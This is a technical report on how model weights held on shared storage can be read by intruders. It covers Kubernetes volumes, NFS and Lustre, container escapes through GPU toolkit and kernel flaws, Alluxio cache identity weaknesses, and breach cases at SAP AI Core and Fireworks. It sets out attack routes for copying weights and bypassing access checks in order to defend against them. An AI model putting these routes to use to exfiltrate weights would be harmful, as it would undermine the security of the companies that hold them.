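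*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft written with staff from AI companies, would put all systems that need direct access to the weights into isolated "Weight Enclaves". Only signed code could run there, which would make it harder for an intruder to gain root. The draft also requires GPUs and similar processors to protect the weights even if the host machine is compromised. The weights would arrive encrypted and only the processor could decrypt them, so an intruder with root on the node could copy the files but not use them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and proposes a sealed, tamper-resistant device that would both store the weights and run the model, leaving no weights file for a node to mount.

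Current hardware doesn't fully provide this protection. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on a protected environment in the host's main processor, whereas under the draft, the GPU would control that isolation. In an ordinary fleet, where the host reads the weights unencrypted before passing them to the GPU, root on the node can copy whatever the file server sends.

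## What containers and Kubernetes volumes do and do not isolate

An intruder who exploits a bug in the inference software usually starts inside a container, without root on the node. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the machine's files, processes and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the node. The container's view determines which directories of the share the intruder can open. Kubernetes and the node maintain that view, not the file server, so it no longer limits an intruder who escapes the container and gains root on the node.

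### How a weight directory reaches a container

Kubernetes places containers on machines and restarts them when they fail. It groups containers that run together into a pod, and it sorts pods and other objects into namespaces, often one per team. Ihara (2026), in *Lustre on Kubernetes*, shows how storage reaches a pod with the Lustre product of his employer, DDN:

1. The administrator defines a storage class, which gives the filesystem's address and the CSI driver that handles it.
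2. A user submits a persistent volume claim, a request for storage of a certain size.
3. The driver creates a directory on the filesystem and sets a quota on it. Kubernetes records the directory as a persistent volume and ties it to the claim.
4. When Kubernetes places a pod that uses the claim, the driver makes the directory available on that node, mounting the share if necessary.
5. The container software bind-mounts the directory into the container, for instance at `/data`. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second path, without copying it or opening a new connection to the server.

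Weights often exist before any pod needs them. In that case, the administrator can define the persistent volume by hand and point it at a directory such as `/models/model-a`.

In Ihara's example, the node has the whole filesystem mounted at `/exafs`, and the volume is one directory inside it. The application in the container finds only that directory at `/data`. Its reads go through the node's Lustre client, which may be why Ihara measured the same bandwidth on ten nodes with and without Kubernetes.

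Kubernetes uses tokens or certificates to authenticate the people who submit these requests, but their identity doesn't reach the filesystem. The file server receives the UID of the process in the container, and whoever writes the pod's settings can usually choose that UID.

### Which component enforces each limit

| Limit | What enforces it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Which claims a pod can use | Kubernetes API server, by namespace | Control plane |
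| Which directory the container can open | CSI driver and container software | Node |
| Whether the container can write | Kernel, through the mount's read-only flag | Node |
| Which UID and groups the process starts with | Container software | Node |
| Which files that UID can read | File server, using the numbers it receives | Server |

A pod can use only the volume claims in its own namespace, and this is the only Kubernetes limit that applies before the pod reaches a node. By default, however, anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace can mount any claim there. NVIDIA's Dynamo guide, for example, uses a temporary pod to mount the model claim and list its folders. The same permission would let a user copy the weights. Unless a policy forbids it, a pod can also request a directory on the host, which bypasses claims.

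*Towards Enabling Hostile Multi-tenancy in Kubernetes*, by Kanso, Oks and colleagues at Microsoft, states that Kubernetes was not designed for tenants who attack each other. It argues that namespaces and access roles separate tenants logically but do not provide the strong isolation needed against hostile tenants.

The operator chooses which directories each container can access. In NVIDIA's guide, every worker mounts the whole cache of downloaded models. If that cache holds several models, a worker for model A can open model B's folder without escaping from its container. Giving each model a separate claim, or mounting only that model's subdirectory of a shared claim, would prevent this.

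The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) describes this arrangement as common in recent shared AI systems. The organisation, which develops Lustre, praises the arrangement's flexibility, because an operator can add and remove tenants at any time, but warns that isolation is "fully dependent on [Kubernetes]/Container security". Lustre also normally assigns each client to a single tenant, so if two tenants' containers run on one node, the server applies the same policy to both. New work on per-mount tenant keys aims to change that.

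A container may also be able to reach the file server directly over the network. Many clusters rewrite traffic leaving a pod so that it carries the node's address, which the server accepts. An intruder with root in the container could then send NFS requests for the whole export, bypassing the bind mount. Because the node handles the mount, pods normally don't need to contact the file server, and the operator can block that traffic. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, similarly warns that code in an isolated environment for AI agents doesn't have to break out if it finds one open network path.

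### What an attacker gains on the host

Root on the node can open every volume mounted there, regardless of which pod or namespace uses it. If the driver has mounted the whole filesystem, as in Ihara's example, the other models are already available at a local path.

In Ihara's demonstration of encrypted volumes, two pods on two nodes used an encrypted volume. On a third node, which ran neither pod, he tried to open a file in the volume as root, using its path. The node had access to the directory, and the read failed only because the node lacked the encryption key. On an unencrypted volume, only file permissions would have protected the file, and root can get around those by switching UID.

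Some drivers mount only the directory that a pod needs, but an intruder with root can try to mount the rest of the share. This works if the node can reach the server over the network and the server allows that node to mount more. Both conditions hold in the example fleet, where the exports line offers all of `/models` to every node. DDN's *A Deep Dive into Secure Multi-Tenancy on Lustre File System* describes the check that Lustre makes at mount time. That check applies to the client machine, so it doesn't matter which container the intruder came from.

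The node may also hold copies of models it served earlier. Ihara describes a Lustre feature that caches files on the node's disk. After one read of a 10 GB file, a second read took no data from Lustre, even though he had cleared the node's memory cache. In his sample settings, the cache starts removing files when it is 90% full, so weights could remain there after the pod that loaded them is gone. Root can read these copies without contacting the file server, so the reads would not appear in the server's logs.

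### How attackers get from a container to the host

Containers need extra software to use a GPU, and researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in that software. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the host's GPU drivers, and part of it runs with high privileges on the host. *NVIDIAScape*, by the security firm Wiz, describes two flaws the firm found in the toolkit, each of which let an attacker take full control of the host.

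The older flaw, CVE-2024-0132, could let a specially made container image gain access to the host's filesystem, according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. It affected the default configuration but not setups that use CDI, a newer way of giving containers access to devices. A SUSE update from November 2025 still covered this flaw, so nodes that rely on packages from their Linux distribution may receive fixes late.

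CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, let a malicious container gain root access to the host. Its severity score is 9.0 out of 10. Wiz warned that a customer of a shared AI service could use it to steal the models of other customers on the same hardware. NVIDIA published its security bulletin in July 2025. Administrators who couldn't upgrade could turn off the optional feature that contained the flaw. For the GPU Operator, which installs the Toolkit on Kubernetes nodes, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists versions up to 25.3.0 as affected, while Wiz also lists 25.3.1. Administrators can check the installed Toolkit version instead of relying on either list.

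The most recent flaw is CVE-2026-24260, which INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists as published on 1 July 2026 with a score of 8.5. Red Hat writes in *CVE-2026-24260* that it might let an attacker run code, gain privileges and alter data. Neither INCIBE nor Red Hat describes it as a container escape, so it is weaker evidence than the two flaws Wiz demonstrated. Red Hat offers a fixed version but no practical workaround.

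| Flaw | Affected Toolkit versions | Impact | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1 | Host filesystem access, leading to host takeover | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 (before 1.17.5 in CDI mode) | Root on the host | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | Code execution and higher privileges | 1.19.1 |

An attacker can exploit either of the flaws that Wiz found only by getting a malicious image started, so the flaws are most dangerous to services that run customers' containers. In a fleet that runs only its own images, an intruder inside a vLLM container would also have to tamper with an image or gain permission to start new containers. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three flaws in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and Kubernetes. These have a similar condition, since an attacker exploits them by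 starting a container with custom mount settings.

Kernel flaws are a greater danger to such a fleet, because an intruder can use them from a container that is already running. In September 2026, the security firm DepthFirst published an exploit for a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-80521, that gives a container root access to the host. Linux's developers had fixed the flaw on 6 August, but Ubuntu had not released the fix for its supported versions, according to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026). Some of Ubuntu's kernels for Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds were also affected. There were no confirmed attacks at the time.

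DepthFirst found the flaw using an AI model trained for that purpose, and used the flaw to win a place in a Google exploit competition. The company concludes that organisations should no longer treat containers as a security boundary. It has a commercial interest in this view, but two other kernel flaws, disclosed in April and July 2026, also let attackers escape from containers. AI helped find both.

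An attack on NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, may be a real-world example of a container escape. The company disclosed on 6 December 2026 that an attacker had used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. Investigators later found malware on some hypervisors, the host systems that run customers' virtual machines. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) stresses that NHN has not explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, or which driver version had the flaw. A container escape is therefore not yet confirmed, and the published reports don't mention stolen weights.

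### What a read-only mount protects

A read-only mount, like a read-only export, prevents tampering but not copying, because loading a model and copying it both require reading the whole file.

Protection against tampering is still worth having, because an intruder who can write to the shared copy could replace a model for every node that loads it later. NVIDIA's Dynamo example mounts the claim in each worker without a read-only flag, so only file permissions keep a compromised worker from changing the weights. Only the download job in that setup has to write to the weights, so the operator can mount the volume read-only everywhere else. Setting the claim's access mode to "ReadOnlyMany" is no substitute, because Kubernetes uses access modes mainly to match claims with volumes and doesn't enforce write protection through them.

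Root on the host can bypass the read-only flag by mounting the share again with write access. A read-only export still blocks root's writes, because the file server rejects them.

A 2026 kernel flaw called Copy Fail weakened even the protection against tampering. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker change the node's in-memory copy of any file the attacker could read. If this works on files from a network share, another program on the same node might load altered weights while the server's copy stays intact. Im also showed how to use the flaw to gain root on the host from inside a pod. Docker (2026) advises using a patched kernel or Docker Engine 29.4.3 or later. Many Kubernetes nodes don't use Docker Engine, so the kernel patch is the more general fix.

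### Defences on the node

Several measures make it harder to get from a container to the host, or reduce what the host can reach. The table shows what an intruder with root on the host can still read with each measure in place.

| Defence | What it restricts | What host root can still read |
|---|---|---|
| User namespaces | Powers of a container's root | Every mounted volume and anything a new mount allows |
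| Strict supplemental groups | Groups that an image can give its process | The same |
| Virtual-machine containers, share mounted by the host | Access from the container to the host's kernel | The same |
| Virtual-machine containers, share mounted inside | The same, and the host needs no mount of its own | Usually the machine's memory, including weights being loaded, and anything the server grants to the host |
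| File client on a DPU | The host's access to the storage network | Every directory the DPU presents to the host |

**User namespaces** give a container its own set of UIDs, so that root in the container maps to an unprivileged UID on the host. An intruder who escapes with only that identity can't mount the share or open other pods' volumes. Kubernetes applies this only to pods that request it, and the volume's filesystem has to support the mapping. NFS on Linux has long lacked that support, so an operator should test the combination before relying on it.

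User namespaces block some container escapes but not others. In *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an engineer who runs build machines for the GNOME software project tried the Copy Fail exploit in containers that used them, and the kernel denied it root access. He published the test on 4 May, two weeks before Im described the route from pod to host, so it doesn't show whether the same setup would stop that route. User namespaces would probably not have stopped CVE-2025-23266, because that flaw was in a privileged process outside the container.

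**Supplemental groups** are the groups a process belongs to besides its primary group. By default, Kubernetes combines the groups in the pod's settings with those listed inside the container image. An image could therefore add its user to the `model-b` group without this appearing in the pod's settings, where an administrator would look. If the weight files belong to that group and have mode 640, the process can read them through any mount that includes their directory.

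Kubernetes' "Strict" policy ignores the image's group list. A second rule must limit which UIDs and groups a pod's author can request, because otherwise the author can request `model-b` directly. The containers must also run without root, because container software by default lets a container's root user change its UID and groups after the container starts. With all three in place, group permissions can separate models between ordinary containers.

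**Virtual-machine containers**, such as Kata Containers, run each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An intruder who exploits a kernel flaw from inside gets root only on that virtual machine. The same applies to a flaw in the GPU driver if the operator assigns the GPU directly to the virtual machine, because the driver then runs inside it. DepthFirst recommends virtual-machine containers for untrusted workloads, and Wiz advises at least one strong barrier such as virtualisation. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products and found that types of isolation, such as virtual machines and containers, separated cleanly on every architectural measure, but products of the same type did not.

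How much Kata protects the weights depends on where the operator mounts the share. Kata normally passes a directory from the host into the virtual machine, so root inside can open only that directory. If the virtual machine mounts the share itself, it is a client of the file server, and root inside it can claim any UID, just like root on an ordinary node. This is safe only if the server restricts what each virtual machine can mount. A bad configuration could leave the weights more exposed, because an intruder would not have to escape to the host first.

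Virtual machines also have flaws. In October 2026, a researcher showed that code in one of Vercel's virtual machines could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each network packet it sent. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed the leak on its live service. The researcher also gained root on a host, but only on his own test machines, and there was no sign of real attacks. Copying a 15 GB model this way would take about 470 million packets, even if the attacker could choose which memory to read. Passwords and encryption keys in the host's memory would be a more practical target.

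**A DPU** is a network card with its own processor and operating system. The operator can run the NFS or Lustre client on the card, which presents selected directories to the host as if they were on a local device. The host has no direct connection to the storage network and holds no storage keys, so root on the host can't mount the rest of the share. Of the four measures, only this one still limits an intruder who has root on the host.

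The DPU still has to present the weights that the node serves, and an intruder with root on the node can copy them. If the DPU presents all ten models so that the node can switch between them quickly, it protects none of them. The operator therefore has to change the selection from a system the node can't control whenever the node switches models. The host must also be unable to reconfigure the DPU or install new software on it, and the data centre has to block any other network route to the file server. There seems to be no published test of this design against an intruder with root on an inference node. If the file server offers the whole share to the DPU, anyone who takes over the DPU can also get all ten models.

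## How caching layers such as Alluxio change who can read

A cache such as Alluxio reads the backing store with its own credentials, so the store can't check which user will receive the data. If the store's permissions let one team read a model and keep another out, those permissions stop working once both teams read through the cache. The cache then needs its own permissions, and Alluxio's defaults are in some ways weaker than an NFS server's.

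### How the cache's key replaces the user's

A node that reads weights directly from Amazon's S3 signs each request with a secret key. S3 verifies the signature and checks the signer's account against the policy of the bucket, the top-level folder that holds the files. The signature is stronger than an NFS credential because a client can't sign for an account whose key it doesn't have.

With Alluxio, the administrator attaches the bucket to a path in Alluxio's directory tree. In an example from Alluxio's *Underlying Storage*, a bucket folder appears at `/data`, and Alluxio passes reads on to the store. The mount definition can include an S3 access key and secret key, as in a sample configuration from Alluxio, and the cache uses that key to fetch files, whichever user requests them. An administrator can give each mount a different key, which overrides any global one. This limits what each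 key can open, but all users of a mount still share its key.

The same thing happens with HDFS, the filesystem of the Hadoop data-processing software. Companies often manage HDFS permissions with Apache Ranger, a central tool for access policies. Alluxio's *Apache Ranger Integration* tells administrators to grant access to the account that runs Alluxio, such as `alluxio`, and describes Ranger's permissions as "automatically inherited" by Alluxio. But if HDFS receives every request from the `alluxio` account, the HDFS policies can limit only what the cache as a whole may fetch.

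In an older enterprise edition of Alluxio, the master could obtain a temporary S3 credential for each user and pass it to the workers, according to Alluxio's *Security* for that edition. S3 could then refuse a user whose request made the cache fetch a file, but not a later user who read the cached copy, because that read wouldn't reach S3.

### A read from cache miss to cache hit

Suppose the example fleet keeps its weights in S3 and reads them through the enterprise edition of Alluxio, with a worker on every node. A vLLM process on node 17 opens a file under `/data/model-a`:

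1. The node's kernel passes the request to the FUSE process, which is an Alluxio client.
2. The FUSE process computes from the file's path that the worker on node 203 is responsible for it, and sends the request there.
3. The worker on node 203 has no copy, so it reads the file from S3 with the cache's key.
4. It keeps a copy on its own disk and sends the data to node 17.

An hour later, a process on node 340 opens the same file. The node's FUSE process also contacts node 203, which now returns the copy from its disk. This read doesn't reach S3, so the bucket's policy can't block it.

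Some reads don't reach a worker. According to Alluxio's *POSIX API*, a request passes through the kernel, the FUSE process and then the Alluxio system, and any of them can serve it from its own cache. The current enterprise edition turns on kernel caching by default, so a second container on node 17 that opens the file may get the weights from the node's memory.

Caching can also delay a change in permissions. By default, the kernel keeps a file's attributes, including its permissions, for 60 seconds. A change to the bucket's policy may not affect cached files at all, since it doesn't delete the copies. An operator who wants to revoke a team's access to a model has to change the cache's rules as well as the bucket's.

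### What the open-source edition checks

Alluxio's *Security* documentation for the open-source edition describes a default mode, SIMPLE, in which the client identifies itself with a username. The username normally comes from the operating system, but a setting on the client, `alluxio.security.login.username`, overrides it. The documentation calls this authentication, but the client doesn't have to prove the name, so in Noveck's terms it is only identification.

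This is weaker than AUTH_SYS because an intruder doesn't need root to impersonate another user. An intruder with only the inference process's account, the client software and a network path to the cache could start a separate Alluxio client and set the username to anyone's. The account that runs the Alluxio master is a superuser, so a client that uses that account's name should get full access.

Alluxio applies Unix-style permissions if the administrator has turned them on. It looks up a user's groups by username, so a client can't add itself to the `model-b` group, but it can give the name of an account in that group. By default, files created through Alluxio get mode 644 and directories get 755, so any user can read them. An older Ranger guide from Alluxio sets the umask to 077 instead, which gives access only to the owner.

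The FUSE mount weakens these permissions further. Alluxio checks every request against the user who launched the FUSE process, not the user who opened the file. Alluxio documents this as a known limitation. If one FUSE process serves the whole node and its account can read all ten models, then every program with access to the mount can read them, regardless of its UID. Giving each model its own group therefore has no effect through this mount, although on NFS it stops an intruder who lacks root.

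An Alluxio FUSE mount checks permissions using the account that launched the FUSE process, whichever of its several ownership policies is in use. These policies affect the owners that the mount records and displays. One of them shows each file's real user and group, so a directory listing may look as if the usual Unix rules apply.

The operator could instead run a separate FUSE process for each model, under an account that can read only that model. Fluid, the cache manager that NetEase uses, can start Alluxio under a chosen UID and GID. Nanjing University's *Example* demonstrates this with an account called `fluid-user-1`. By default, FUSE allows access only to the user who mounted the filesystem, which would keep out other accounts on the node. But many containers run under different UIDs and get "permission denied" errors. The usual fix is the `allow_other` option, which opens the mount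 to everyone.

The open-source edition also has no service-level encryption. Alluxio tells users to encrypt sensitive data in the application or in the backing store. Encryption in the backing store protects its disks, but if the store decrypts the weights before sending them, the cached copies are readable.

Programs can also read from the open-source edition through a proxy that accepts S3-style web requests. By default, the proxy doesn't verify request signatures, according to VulnCheck's *Alluxio through 2.9.5 S3 REST Proxy Authentication Bypass via Unverified Request Signature*. An attacker can therefore put any username in a request and read, change or delete that user's data. OSV's *CVE-2026-79787*, an entry published in a public database of flaws on 25 August 2026, rates the severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists no fixed version. The flaw gives an attacker roughly the same access that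 SIMPLE already gives any Alluxio client, but the attacker doesn't need Alluxio's software. Operators who don't use the proxy should turn it off.

Even a correct permission check on the master may not protect the data, because the workers hold it. In Alluxio's older enterprise edition, workers had no information about file permissions. An optional feature, off by default, made the master issue a signed token stating what the client could read, and workers checked the token before sending data. Without this feature, a modified client that could identify the piece of a file it wanted might have been able to skip the master's check and request that piece from a worker. The tokens lasted an hour by default and were only as reliable as the master's identification of the user. That edition could identify users with Kerberos, a system in which clients prove their identity to a central service.

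### What the enterprise edition checks in 2026

In the current enterprise edition, which Alluxio sells for AI work, the Kubernetes software automatically creates a volume claim that by default gives a pod the entire directory tree, according to Alluxio's *POSIX API* for this edition. Pods on the same node can share one FUSE process. A team in another Kubernetes namespace can reach the same tree by creating its own claim, so namespaces don't separate the data unless a policy controls who may create such claims.

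Alluxio recommends isolating tenants with volumes that last only as long as the pod and expose a single subdirectory, set by the `mountPath` attribute. For example, model A's container could mount only `/weights/model-a`. An earlier method, `subPath`, also limited a container to a subdirectory, but the mount often failed to recover after the FUSE process crashed. Alluxio's *AI 3.9-16.0.0 Release Notes* present `mountPath` as a way to isolate tenants that share a Kubernetes cluster.

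Like the bind mounts that CSI drivers create, the subdirectory doesn't confine an intruder with root on the node. Anyone who can create pods could request `/weights/model-b` instead, unless the cluster rejects pods with the wrong path.

Programs can also reach the cache through an S3-style interface or, with Hadoop software, through a Hadoop client. According to Alluxio's *Client APIs*, the FUSE and S3 interfaces lead to the same cached data, so a strict rule on one does little to protect the data if the other stays open. The table compares the access rules for the three interfaces.

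| Interface | Proof of identity | Permission check | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Signed token, if enabled | Ranger, on the workers | Accepts everyone, no permission check |
| Hadoop | Signed token, if enabled | Ranger, set up on the client | Administrator must enable it |
| FUSE | Not in the authentication guide | Not in the authorization guide | Mounts the whole tree |

The S3 interface has the best protection. Alluxio's *Authentication* describes how a company's login service issues each user or program a signed token with its name, groups and roles. The worker checks the signature and expiry time, and optionally that the token was meant for Alluxio. A client can't change the name in the token without invalidating the signature. But the operator has to turn this on. Alluxio's *Release Notes* for version 3.8 list `PassAllAuthenticator` as the default authenticator and authorization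 as off by default.

Ranger can then decide what each user may read. For the S3 interface, according to Alluxio's *Authorization*, the administrator installs the Ranger check on the workers, where an intruder on another machine can't change it. For Hadoop, the administrator enables the check in the client's settings. This suggests that the check also runs on the client and, if so, someone with root access there can remove it. Ranger policies refer to paths in Alluxio, not files in the bucket, so the operator can't simply reuse the bucket's policy and has to keep the two consistent.

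Alluxio's documentation leaves it unclear whether authorization works for FUSE, the interface that vLLM would normally use. The FUSE guide refers readers who want finer control to instructions called "Enabling Authorization for FUSE". But the authorization guide, whose examples use version 3.9-16.0.0, covers only S3 and Hadoop, and the authentication guide doesn't list FUSE. The feature may be newer than those guides, since Alluxio's *Release Notes* list a later version, 3.9-17.1.2, from 15 November 2026.

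An operator who wants to rely on this check should ask Alluxio which component makes it and how that component identifies the user. If the FUSE process makes the check, root on the node can alter the process. If the worker makes it but accepts a username from the FUSE process, root can send a different name. The check would stop root on a client only if the worker verified a token that the client couldn't forge, and even then root could use any other token on the node.

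Version 3.9 also has a separate FUSE mode with fuller support for Unix file operations. Alluxio's *FUSE Full POSIX Workspace* lists commands to change a file's owner and permissions, which the basic mount doesn't support. But it describes no check on individual users, so setting a file's permissions to 640 there may not keep other users out. This FUSE mode also doesn't save files to the backing store automatically, so it is a poor place for the master copy of the weights.

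Managed versions of Alluxio are no stricter by default. Alibaba Cloud uses SIMPLE authentication unless the customer changes it. Tencent Cloud's *Support for Authentication* shows how to add Ranger, but Ranger is off until the customer enables it. Its sample configuration also lets the `hadoop` account act as any user, so anyone who could pass as `hadoop` would have everyone's permissions.

### When a bucket policy no longer separates two teams

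Suppose teams A and B share the fleet. The bucket's policy lets team A read `model-a` and denies team B access. The policy must also let Alluxio read the model, or Alluxio couldn't load it for team A.

A process on one of team B's nodes tries to read `model-a` directly from S3 with team B's key, and S3 denies the request. The process then opens the same file under `/data`. If team A has already loaded the model, a worker returns the cached copy. If not, the worker fetches the file from S3 with the cache's key, which S3 accepts. The bucket's administrator could check the policy and find nothing wrong with it.

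Removing the cache from the policy would also break team A's access, so the operator has to block team B's access somewhere else. The table shows the effect of several measures, assuming the enterprise edition without the undocumented FUSE check and a container process that can reach the cache only through its mount.

| Measure | Process in team B's container | Root on team B's node |
|---|---|---|
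| Bucket policy only | Can read model A | Can read model A |
| Container sees only `/weights/model-b` | Cannot read | Can read model A |
| Ranger on the S3 interface, FUSE still mounted in full | Can read model A | Can read model A |
| Ranger on the S3 interface as the only way in, workers on other machines | Cannot read | Cannot read |
| Separate cache and key for each team, on separate machines and networks | Cannot read | Cannot read |

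The subdirectory setting is the simplest, and it stops an intruder who hasn't escaped the container. To stop an intruder with root on team B's node, the operator needs to check access on a machine that the intruder doesn't control. Ranger can do this on the S3 interface, but only if the tokens are verified and a firewall blocks the nodes from the workers' other services. Using S3 also slows the loading of `.safetensors` files, a common format for weights, because Alluxio's optimised loading for them works only through FUSE.

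Giving each team its own cache avoids relying on Alluxio to identify users correctly. S3 won't accept the key in team B's cache for `model-a`, so the bucket's policy controls access again, but by team rather than by user. The firewall must also block team B's nodes from reaching team A's workers. Alluxio's *Multi-Tenancy and Cluster Federation* describes a reference design with several clusters behind a gateway that checks tokens. Separate caches would need more space, because a base model that both teams use would be stored in both.

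If Alluxio's workers run on the GPU nodes, team B's node may hold pieces of team A's model on its own disk. If Alluxio spread the example fleet's 8 TB evenly over 500 workers with one copy of each file, each node would hold about 16 GB. That is too little for a whole model of this size, but root on the node could read those pieces without sending a request to Alluxio.

The S3 key is more valuable to an intruder. A worker needs the key to fetch files, so an intruder with root on that node can probably take it from the worker's settings or memory. A FUSE client in the enterprise edition may also need a key, for reads that bypass a failed worker. With the key, the intruder could download every model it can access, and Ranger's rules in the cache wouldn't apply. The operator should therefore give the cache a read-only key for the weights alone. If possible, S3 should also reject requests made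 with the key from outside the company's network, though that wouldn't stop downloads from the compromised node.

### Where Fluid puts the store's keys

Fluid makes it easier to run a separate cache for each model. NVIDIA's *Model Caching with Fluid* sets one up in Kubernetes for Llama 3.3 70B. The administrator creates a Dataset object, which gives the address of the model's folder in the store, and an AlluxioRuntime object, which starts the cache. A third object loads the model into the cache in advance. Fluid then creates a volume claim, and the vLLM container mounts it at `/model`.

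The vLLM container never receives the store's key. An intruder inside it can copy the mounted model but won't find a key there to download others from the store. This is safer than giving every inference container its own S3 key, provided the store's key isn't easy to find elsewhere.

In NVIDIA's example, the access key and secret key appear in plain text in the Dataset, so anyone allowed to view that object in Kubernetes can copy them. Both are `minioadmin`, the default administrator login for MinIO, an S3-style storage program. The Dataset covers only one model's folder, but an administrator's key would give access to the whole store. These are sample values, and an operator who replaced them with a read-only key for that folder would have one cache and one limited key per model.

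Fluid can also take the keys from a Kubernetes Secret, an object meant for passwords, as the Fluid guide *accelerate different storage* shows. The Dataset then contains only the Secret's name, and Kubernetes can restrict access to the Secret separately. This hides the keys from people who manage datasets, but the cache still has to load them to read the store.

For performance, NVIDIA advises keeping the cache close to vLLM, the software most exposed to attack. In its tests, the model started fastest, in about 80 seconds, when a single node held the whole cached model and also ran vLLM. An intruder who escaped from the vLLM container would find the cached weights in that node's memory, and probably the key. Putting the cache on another node would separate it from vLLM, but start-up then took about 18 minutes in NVIDIA's tests, longer than downloading the model from the internet. That test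 used a multi-node cache, which was slow even when vLLM ran on one of its nodes, so a better-tuned cache might narrow the gap.

### How other designs identify the reader

Other filesystems that sit in front of object storage handle identity differently. Linux Kernel Journey's *In‑Depth Analysis of JuiceFS Permission Management* describes how JuiceFS, which also uses FUSE, applies Unix permissions and access control lists to individual users and offers root squash and all squash. This makes JuiceFS closer to NFS than Alluxio's FUSE mount is, and it probably shares NFS's weakness if the client supplies the UID. HPE's FUSE client for its Data Fabric storage uses a ticket, a file that proves an identity to the cluster. HPE's *Managing the FUSE-Based POSIX Client* explains that, unless the ticket permits impersonation, all operations run under the ticket's UID even if someone else is logged in.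 Everyone who uses that mount therefore has the same access, as with Alluxio. The client can limit the mount to one tenant's directory, but that setting is off by default.

A node can also mount a cloud bucket directly, with a program such as s3fs. The bucket's policy then applies to the key that the mount uses, so giving each team a different key keeps their access separate. But the key stays on the node for as long as the mount exists. Apache Gravitino, a catalogue for data spread over several stores, reduces this risk by keeping the main key on its own server and giving clients temporary tokens that open only the set of files they asked for. An intruder with root on the node could still use a stolen token until it expired, and could keep requesting new ones as long as the server accepted requests from that node.

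## Documented cases of access to shared AI storage

There seems to be no published case of an intruder copying a company's finished model weights from a shared filesystem. In the closest case, security researchers were able to read other customers' files without credentials on the file shares behind an AI service. Criminals later accessed some incomplete weights at Fireworks AI, but the company hasn't disclosed how it stored them.

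| Case | What happened | Relevance to weights on a share |
|---|---|---|
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Researchers read six NFS shares | High for the method, but they reported no weights on the shares |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Criminals accessed datasets and incomplete weights | Uncertain, because the type of storage is unknown |
| FreeBSD NFS server flaw, March 2026 | A researcher took over a test server | High for servers that use the affected module |
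| Linux NFS server flaw, February 2026 | A researcher corrupted a test server's memory | Moderate, because nobody has shown a takeover |

### SAP AI Core

SAP AI Core is a cloud service on which companies train and run AI models. For the study *SAPwned*, researchers at the security firm Wiz started as an ordinary SAP customer with basic permissions. They submitted a job, which SAP ran in a Kubernetes pod. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to get that far, because the service is meant to run customers' code.

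SAP rejected jobs that asked to run as root and blocked almost all traffic to its internal network with Istio, a network proxy running in a second container in the same pod. But customers could choose any UID except root's, and the traffic rules exempted 1337, the UID that Istio itself used. The researchers ran their job under that UID and could then reach the internal network freely.

There, Wiz's researchers found six instances of EFS, Amazon's managed file storage, which clients reach over NFS. None required credentials, so the researchers could list and read the files with ordinary open-source NFS tools. The shares held large amounts of code and training data, in folders named by customer ID. Wiz doesn't mention weights among the files.

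The researchers needed only a network path to the file server to read the shares. They didn't have root, even in their own container, and weren't using a mount that SAP had given them. Changing their UID helped because it removed the network block, not because a file belonged to that UID. A server with Linux's default port check might have refused them.

SAP blocked traffic from containers to the file server, but the block ran inside the customer's own pod and exempted a UID that the customer could use. If SAP had enforced the rule on the node or in the network, the UID in the pod would have made no difference.

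The researchers also found a route to customers' models that bypassed the shares. An old deployment tool on the internal network accepted commands from anyone, and they used it to become administrators of the whole Kubernetes cluster. Wiz writes that an attacker with this access could have stolen models, datasets and code directly from other customers' pods. Wiz thinks stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced the takeover to a minor incident.

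Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz reported bypassing the fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May, and Wiz says nobody compromised customer data. Kovacs counts five flaws in total in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access*.

### EFS defaults since the SAP study

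The EFS default that exposed SAP's shares had not changed by July 2026. According to AWS's documentation, unless the customer writes a policy for an EFS filesystem, any client that can connect to its mount target (its address on the customer's network) has full access without authenticating. To check identities with IAM, Amazon's system for accounts and permissions, the customer also has to mount the filesystem with Amazon's helper program.

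Some deployment tools have stricter defaults. A user on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer forum, couldn't mount a filesystem created with CDK, a tool that sets up cloud resources from code. According to the accepted answer, CDK adds a restrictive policy by default. The answer is undated, so it's unclear whether Amazon introduced this policy after the SAP study. The first suggested fix is to allow anonymous access again, which would also restore the weakness that Wiz exploited.

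### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI, an inference company that caches its models with Alluxio, disclosed two breaches from October 2026. On 6 October it discovered that an intruder was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read settings from customers' evaluation jobs, including API keys and access tokens. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks at first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks reported that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights from a limited set of accounts.

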